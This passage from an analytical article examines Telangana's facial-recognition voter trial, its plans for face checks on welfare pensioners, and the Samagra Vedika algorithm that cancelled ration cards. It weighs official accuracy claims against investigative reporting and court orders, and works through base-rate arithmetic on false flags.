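The News Minute's *'Telangana govt under BRS used electoral roll photos for facial recognition'* describes two screens from Kompally, shown in the state's slides, on which the app declared a woman a valid voter and returned two entries with different voter ID numbers. Either the roll contained duplicates or the software had also matched her to somebody else. On one screen the serial numbers were consecutive, so the second entry may have belonged to a relative at the same address.

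### Match rates and impostors

Officials gave several success rates. An official quoted by The Indian Express gave a range of 65% to 86%, which RT's *'Needs fine-tuning, but no glitches'* repeated with a figure of about 4,200 voters. Kompally's municipal commissioner and a senior official who spoke to PTI both said nearly 80%. TSTS gave an average of 78% in a letter that the state commission released in reply to IFF's information request. These figures are consistent if the range describes individual stations and 80% is a rounded average.

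Allie's data also support the number of voters, since they show about 7,000 eligible voters at the ten stations and imply a turnout of roughly 61%, or about 4,300 people. The Hans India's *Hyderabad* reports the municipal commissioner's claim that officials tested the app on 7,000 voters, but she seems to have given the number of eligible voters.

The software had a 78% match rate, failing to recognise more than 900 of 4,200 voters. TSTS blamed poor lighting and network trouble. The official who spoke to PTI also blamed old ID photos, and thought the match rate would have exceeded 90% with newer ones. But officials promoting RTDAI had said it could recognise a face after up to 20 years of change. Poorly lit polling stations and old photos on file are also normal in Indian elections. Pensioners may have got better results partly because they could choose their lighting and take another selfie.

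None of these percentages measures how well the app catches impostors. If five of the 4,200 voters had been impostors, catching all of them rather than none would have changed the match rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. An app that showed a green tick to everybody would have had a 100% match rate. To measure false acceptances, TSTS would have needed volunteers to pose as other voters, which they could have done in a rehearsal.

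Even flagging every impostor would not have helped the officers much, because five impostors would have received the same red tick as more than 900 genuine voters. Fewer than one in 180 red ticks would have marked an impostor, and an officer who sees that many false alarms soon learns to ignore them.

Nobody lost a vote because of a failed match. The state commission had ruled this out in advance, and polling officials told The News Minute (*Facial recognition used in Telangana booths as pilot, not all voters informed*) that everyone the app failed to identify could still vote. But the trial may have reduced turnout. Allie compared the ten stations using the app with the other 26 and found turnout 6.7 percentage points lower at the ten. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive rather than firm. With statistical controls, his estimates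 of the gap ranged from 5.5 to 9.7 points.

The possible reasons he considers are longer queues, impostors moving to other stations, and fear of surveillance. Fear is plausible, since police had used facial recognition on protesters, many of them Muslim, a few weeks earlier. But the evidence that turnout fell more where more Muslims lived depends on the method of analysis. If the whole gap is real, about 470 people stayed away. The commission found four cases of impersonation in the state that year, and none in Kompally's district.

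### Consent, deletion and the law

The commission announced the trial four days before the vote and held a press conference, but several voters told The News Minute that nobody had explained the photograph or asked for their consent. There were no notices at the stations. Voters could not refuse the photograph, as M. Ashok Kumar, the commission's secretary, confirmed in a Reuters report by Radhakrishna. Because people must vote at their assigned station, they could avoid the camera only by not voting.

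Asaduddin Owaisi, the member of parliament for Hyderabad, leads AIMIM, a party with mainly Muslim support. He asked whether voters had consented, which law permitted the technology and what would prevent misuse of the data (Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana polls first to use facial recognition*). AIMIM was the only party to object, and it did not ask the commission to drop the trial until the day before the vote.

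The commission promised to erase the photographs from the phones and the server, and TSTS, the company that ran the trial, later wrote that it had done so. Screens from Kompally raise doubt about this because they appeared, with voters' faces and ID numbers, in a government presentation dated February 2023, which Kodali found on a government training institute's website. The screens may come from a demonstration before polling day, but somebody still kept identifiable voters' pictures for three years.

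IFF asked the commission to state its legal authority. The commission cited Article 243-ZA of the constitution, which puts it in charge of municipal elections. Anushka Jain, a lawyer at IFF, replied in the foundation's *Illegal use of Facial Recognition for Voter Verification in Telangana* that a general power to run elections is not enough. She argued that using the technology without a specific law violates the Puttaswamy judgment on privacy, which also requires proportionate means and safeguards against abuse. She also warned that a 78% accuracy rate would keep people from voting.

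Her warning applies to a system that can turn people away, which Kompally's couldn't. The argument that the trial was disproportionate is stronger. Stopping impersonation is a legitimate aim, but it is hard to justify photographing every voter when the state had four known cases, especially with an app whose ability to catch impostors nobody had measured. The trial cost only Rs 102,000 (about $1,400), so cost did not prevent a proper test.

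Allie reports that the commission nevertheless planned to use the app at 150 stations in Hyderabad's municipal elections that December, but cancelled the plan after technical difficulties. In March 2021 a Hyderabad start-up, Syntizen, checked voters' faces in a state trial of electronic voting, according to Telangana Today's *Contactless authentication system introduced in Mancherial, Jangaon on pilot basis*. Kodali told Rizwan that similar systems have since appeared in municipal elections in Bihar, in eastern India.

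### Face checks for welfare pensions

The state's more recent plans concern people who receive welfare pensions, rather than retired state employees. Telangana pays welfare pensions to poor elderly people, widows, disabled people and others under a scheme called Cheyutha, formerly Aasara. It covers 4.5 million people after an expansion in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana CM's Diwali Gift to 4.5 Lakh Under Cheyutha* (2026).

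Many pensioners collect their money at post offices with a fingerprint, but age and manual work wear fingerprints away. India's national auditor, the CAG, found in *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* that fingerprint checks failed for 9% of beneficiaries in March 2021. When a check failed, a village official used his own fingerprint to release the payment. The checks had failed repeatedly for 21,536 people, for 7 to 30 months. In the places the auditors visited, officials kept poor records of who received the money, or none at all.

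So there is a case for trying face matching instead. In 2025 the postal department planned to pay welfare pensions using facial recognition at about 5,700 post offices, probably from August, according to Telangana Today's *Aasara pensioners in Telangana to soon get payments through facial recognition*. If the 94% accuracy for retired employees held for these pensioners, face matching would fail for about 270,000 of 4.5 million people, compared with about 405,000 at the fingerprint failure rate. That would be an improvement, but those 270,000 people would still depend on an official's discretion.

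The rate may not hold for welfare pensioners, many of whom are older, poorer or ill. The retired employees chose to use the app and had a smartphone within reach. The Pulitzer Center published an account of a bedridden woman in Rajasthan, born in 1933 according to her papers, whose face check kept failing in a dark room. The test required her to blink at the phone, but she was hard of hearing and couldn't follow the instruction.

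In December 2025 Chief Minister A. Revanth Reddy said that the state would make facial recognition compulsory for pensioners and other welfare recipients, because of complaints that ineligible people were claiming benefits. Telangana Today's *Facial recognition to be mandatory for pensioners, welfare scheme beneficiaries soon* (2025) reports fears that the real purpose was to cut the number of recipients. A face check can confirm that the person collecting a pension is the one on the list, but not that they are poor enough to qualify.

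The state has since relied on visits to verify new applicants. Andhrajyothy reported that guidelines from September 2026 require officials to verify each case in the field. In November, staff surveyed applicants and entered their details in a Cheyutha verification app. It is unclear whether the app compares faces, or whether the compulsory checks announced in 2025 have begun.

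## Samagra Vedika and Ranjan's defence of automated welfare checks

Telangana has relied on a different system, Samagra Vedika, to judge who is poor enough for welfare. It searches government records for signs that a family owns a car, runs a business or has a member in a regular job. Posidex, the firm that connected voter data to the pension app, built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations that year and had moved most welfare schemes onto it by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), the text of an investigation that Al Jazeera published that January.

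Rations are the best-documented use. A ration card, officially a food security card, lets a family buy grain at a token price. The state issues it to the oldest woman in a household that earns less than Rs 150,000 (about $1,800) a year in the countryside or Rs 200,000 in a city. The family must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job.

### How the system builds a profile

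Government databases often record the same person's name and address in different ways, and Samagra Vedika doesn't depend on a shared ID number. The software therefore has to judge which records belong to one person, a task known as entity resolution. Amnesty International (2024) set out the usual steps in a technical analysis of the system, though Posidex's exact design is not public:

1. **Blocking.** The software cleans the records and groups those that could plausibly belong together. The state had more than 380 million records, and comparing each one with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
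2. **Matching.** It scores each remaining pair for similarity, apparently on name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. Pairs that score above a threshold count as the same person.
3. **Clustering.** It gathers the matched pairs into one profile.

When an official looks up an applicant, the system searches up to 30 databases, then marks the applicant ineligible if a close enough match breaks any of the welfare rules.

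A refusal can therefore be wrong for several reasons. The software may have linked the applicant to a stranger's car, or to a car the applicant sold years ago. The applicant may also own the car but have a family that cannot afford food, for example if the car is an old taxi bought on credit. A better matching algorithm could fix only the first error, because the other two are not failures of entity resolution.

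The system can also infer things that no record states. The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020), an article written for HuffPost India, describes an official typing in the names of a famous sportsperson and their father. Within seconds the system returned 12 records, including four vehicles, and then a family tree with a sibling whom, the official said, the sportsperson had never declared to the government. He was proud of this result, but the same kind of inference can wrongly link a poor man to a car he doesn't own.

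### Bismillah Bee's rations

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her card had entitled the family to up to 12 kg of rice at Rs 1 a kg, when the market price was about Rs 40. The state cancelled it in 2016. Officials then left her renewal application pending for four years and rejected it in 2021, saying the family had a four-wheeler.

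Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw and had mouth cancer, from which he died that year. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The extra name suggests a different person, but people often give a middle name on one form and omit it on another, so software that rejected every such difference would miss many true matches.

ASEEM, a Hyderabad non-profit, helped her get the car's registration number and trace the real owner. Officials accepted that the link was wrong but refused her again, this time because they said her family earned too much. The reporters found that this was also untrue. By January 2024 she had been without rations for more than seven years.

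The wrong link explains the 2021 refusal but may not explain the original cancellation. In 2016 the state was only piloting the system for rations, and the published account gives no reason for the cancellation. The link forced a widow to prove that her husband had not owned a car, which she managed only with outside help.

Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied for a card in 2018. Officials refused her in 2021, also on the grounds that her family owned a four-wheeler. Her family doesn't own one, and her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court said she was eligible but would have to wait until the state next issued cards.

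### The cancelled cards and the Supreme Court's order

Two journalists, Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav, worked on the investigation with Divij Joshi, a lawyer who studies digital government. They spent more than a year on information requests, field visits and consultations with reporters abroad, according to Rebelo's *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (2025). They also read bidding records and interviewed more than a dozen officials, activists and excluded people. The IT department refused them the source code and data formats because Posidex had "rights over" them. Indian law lets officials withhold trade secrets unless the public interest in disclosure is greater, and Amnesty International notes that the department didn't weigh that interest in its reply.

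The reporters found that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards from 2014 to 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. These totals don't measure the algorithm's mistakes, because some of the cancellations predate the system and many cards presumably belonged to people who had died, moved, held two cards or earned too much to qualify.

S.Q. Masood, the activist who works with ASEEM and obtained the Posidex invoice, challenged the cancellations in the Supreme Court after the state's High Court declined to hear his case. On April 27, 2022, two judges ordered Telangana to do field checks on all of the about 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under a 2016 directive from the central government. The News Minute reported that the state had considered 17 parameters before cancelling cards. The judges told the Chief Secretary to explain how it had done so, and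 said the state should have been more cautious.

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those it processed, or 7.5%. The reporters conclude that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, and contrast this with the government's statement that it links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

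The approvals show that thousands of families had lost food they were entitled to, but the percentage is harder to use because it covers only people who applied, who had more reason than most to think they were eligible. If the same rate held for everyone who applied, about 37,000 families would get their cards back, or roughly 2% of all the cancelled cards. Nobody knows the rate among the 1.4 million cardholders who didn't apply, some of whom may never have heard that they could. A family approved in 2022 may also have become poorer since it lost its card, and the approvals don't show whether Samagra Vedika, an old record or a clerk caused the original error. The government's 5% counts wrong tags rather than wrong cancellations, so we can't tell which side is right by comparing the two figures.

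### Ranjan as promoter of the system

In October 2018, long before he had to defend Samagra Vedika, Ranjan offered it to the central government and other states in an email to his counterpart in the central IT ministry. The Supreme Court had restricted the use of Aadhaar three weeks earlier, and he wrote that there was "an immediate need" for 360-degree profiles that did not depend on it.

In a July 2019 speech, which HuffPost India reviewed on video, Ranjan said that from a single name he could produce a person's "entire digital footprint at about 96% accuracy". The Congress party, then in opposition, cited a conference speech by Ranjan that month when it demanded a white paper on the system (Lokmat Times' *Congress accuses TRS Govt of violating privacy of citizens* (2019)). He did not explain what the other 4% consisted of. A family can lose its rations if the system wrongly links it to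 a stranger's car, whereas a missing phone record harms nobody. Four percent of the state's 30 million profiles would be 1.2 million people.

G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, the commissioner for electronic services, made the legal defence. He argued that the state needed no consent because it was only joining data that departments already held, and that protecting welfare money was a legitimate aim under the Puttaswamy judgment. Smitha Krishna Prasad, of the National Law University in Delhi, replied that a legitimate aim is not enough, and that a law allowing one department to collect data does not let others use it for another purpose. Her argument is stronger, since Rao named no statute.

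### Corruption and discretion

Ranjan, then the state's IT secretary, told Al Jazeera in response to its findings that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and were "opaque and misused and led to corruption". He said Samagra Vedika had replaced them with a transparent and accountable method that citizens appreciated. He called the concerns "misgivings" and said every state tries to reduce both kinds of error, paying ineligible people and excluding eligible ones.

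His argument about corruption is serious. An official who alone decides whether a family looks poor can demand a bribe, and a family that cannot pay may go without rations and never appear in any statistics. Software that applies the same rule to everyone's records leaves less room for this. The investigation itself describes a history of officials diverting subsidies and of people lying to get them. The old system may well have excluded more eligible families than the new one, but no published study compares wrongful refusals before and after 2016.

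It is much harder to accept that the new method is transparent, because the state cancelled cards without notice and kept the code secret. Masood says people could once go to a local official and get an explanation, but "now the officials just don't know". Officials also kept some discretion. They could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but the reporters found that they often sided with it against the applicant. Checking eligibility also does not stop theft later in the distribution of rations. Maher Bee buys ration rice from dealers who divert it from the scheme, at Rs 10 a kg instead of Rs 3.

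### What 95% would mean

Two days after the investigation appeared, Ranjan gave a second defence in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). He said the algorithm filtered spurious applications with an efficiency of up to 95%, compared with 84% previously, and that this helped legitimate applicants get prompt attention.

He seems to mean that the system catches 95% of ineligible applicants. That would be a useful improvement, but it leaves out how many eligible people the system flags along with them. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply and 10% are ineligible. The system catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

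| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

Almost a third of the people flagged are eligible. If only 5% of applicants were ineligible, that share would rise to half, with 4,750 eligible and 4,750 ineligible people flagged. Each flag therefore becomes less reliable as a state succeeds in discouraging false claims.

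The rise from 84% to 95% might even have made the overall result worse. In the example, it means catching 1,100 more ineligible people. If the state did this by loosening the matching threshold, and wrongful flags rose from 3% to 5% of eligible applicants, another 1,800 eligible people would miss out on benefits. A better algorithm could have avoided this, but Ranjan did not say how the state raised the figure.

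Amnesty International suspects that the state has a motive to flag too many people rather than too few, because finding fraud justifies the system's cost. Posidex advertises that it can save a state a few billion rupees a year, and the IT department's presentation to the World Bank put savings first and mentioned wrongful accusations much later. The motive is plausible, but no outsider has seen the threshold for flagging, so there is no proof that the state acted on it.

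### Individual checks and the "single case"

Ranjan also told South First that where the system overlooks genuine beneficiaries, "we conduct personalised verifications". These verifications matter more than the 95% figure. In the invented example, officials could visit all 14,000 flagged households before refusing anyone, clear the 4,500 eligible ones, and still make 86,000 fewer visits than if they visited every household. Used this way, Samagra Vedika would be a sensible way to choose whom to visit.

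The known cases went differently. Bismillah Bee said no official came to her house, and she had to find the car's owner herself. The biggest round of field checks on record followed a Supreme Court order, years after most of the families had lost their cards. Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021) reported that in June 2021 the state did plan for revenue inspectors to check 497,000 pending applications, but wanted them to finish within a week, which works out to about 70,000 a day.

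His last point, that Al Jazeera had highlighted "a single case", is wrong. The report names two women and gives the figure of 15,471 approved cards. It also says that the Supreme Court petition lists about ten wrongful exclusions, three of which the reporters visited and confirmed. Masood told South First that his group had helped four people go to the High Court.

Ranjan had also told Al Jazeera that the state bought the system through an open tender, which the reporters didn't dispute. He said several departments had tested it on samples in different places and found "very high levels of accuracy". Those tests would be the best evidence in his favour, but he gave no sample sizes or error rates. The reporters later wrote in a note on their methods, published by the Pulitzer Center, that the government had disclosed no evidence of accuracy.

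In 2023, Amnesty International planned to test EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. Its researchers intended to buy access, enter invented records whose true matches they knew, and measure how often the software made errors and whether it did worse for some groups. The test never took place because the price was too high. It would have covered only the general product, without Telangana's settings and data. The state could run the same test on its own system at far lower cost.

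### Home visits and the unified card

The Congress party, which had demanded the white paper in 2019, at first kept the system after taking office. South First reported in January 2024 that the state was using it for new ration cards.

By 2025 the government was relying more on home visits. Civil supplies teams went door to door to check new applicants' details, including vehicles and electricity bills, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. The state then issued more than 560,000 cards in one round. South First's *No bribes, no brokers* quotes the civil supplies minister, Uttam Kumar Reddy, promising cards without bribes or waiting lists. Ranjan had credited software with ending corruption, and the minister was now promising the same result with home inspections. It is unclear whether the inspectors also saw Samagra Vedika's assessment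 of each family.

In May 2026 Chief Minister A. Revanth Reddy moved back towards automation by ordering the IT department, which Ranjan had left a year earlier, to create a single card holding each resident's welfare details. The data would feed an AI-based profiling system that would "eliminate human interface" in welfare delivery, according to News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card”* (2026).

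South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that IFF and ASEEM asked him in July to drop the plan. They also asked the state to stop using Samagra Vedika until a law governs it, to publish an audit and to carry out the Supreme Court's 2022 order on field checks. Their letter implies that Samagra Vedika is still running but doesn't identify which welfare decisions depend on it.

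One use they describe would send each death certificate straight to the pension database to remove the dead person's name. This could stop relatives from collecting the pension, but a certificate linked to the wrong person would cut off somebody who is alive. Rebelo reports that living people have already lost their pensions in the northern state of Haryana, where a family database marked them as dead. Ranjan's defence in 2024 depended on officials checking such cases one by one. The chief minister's plan would remove that check, which IFF and ASEEM want the state to guarantee before it denies anyone a benefit.
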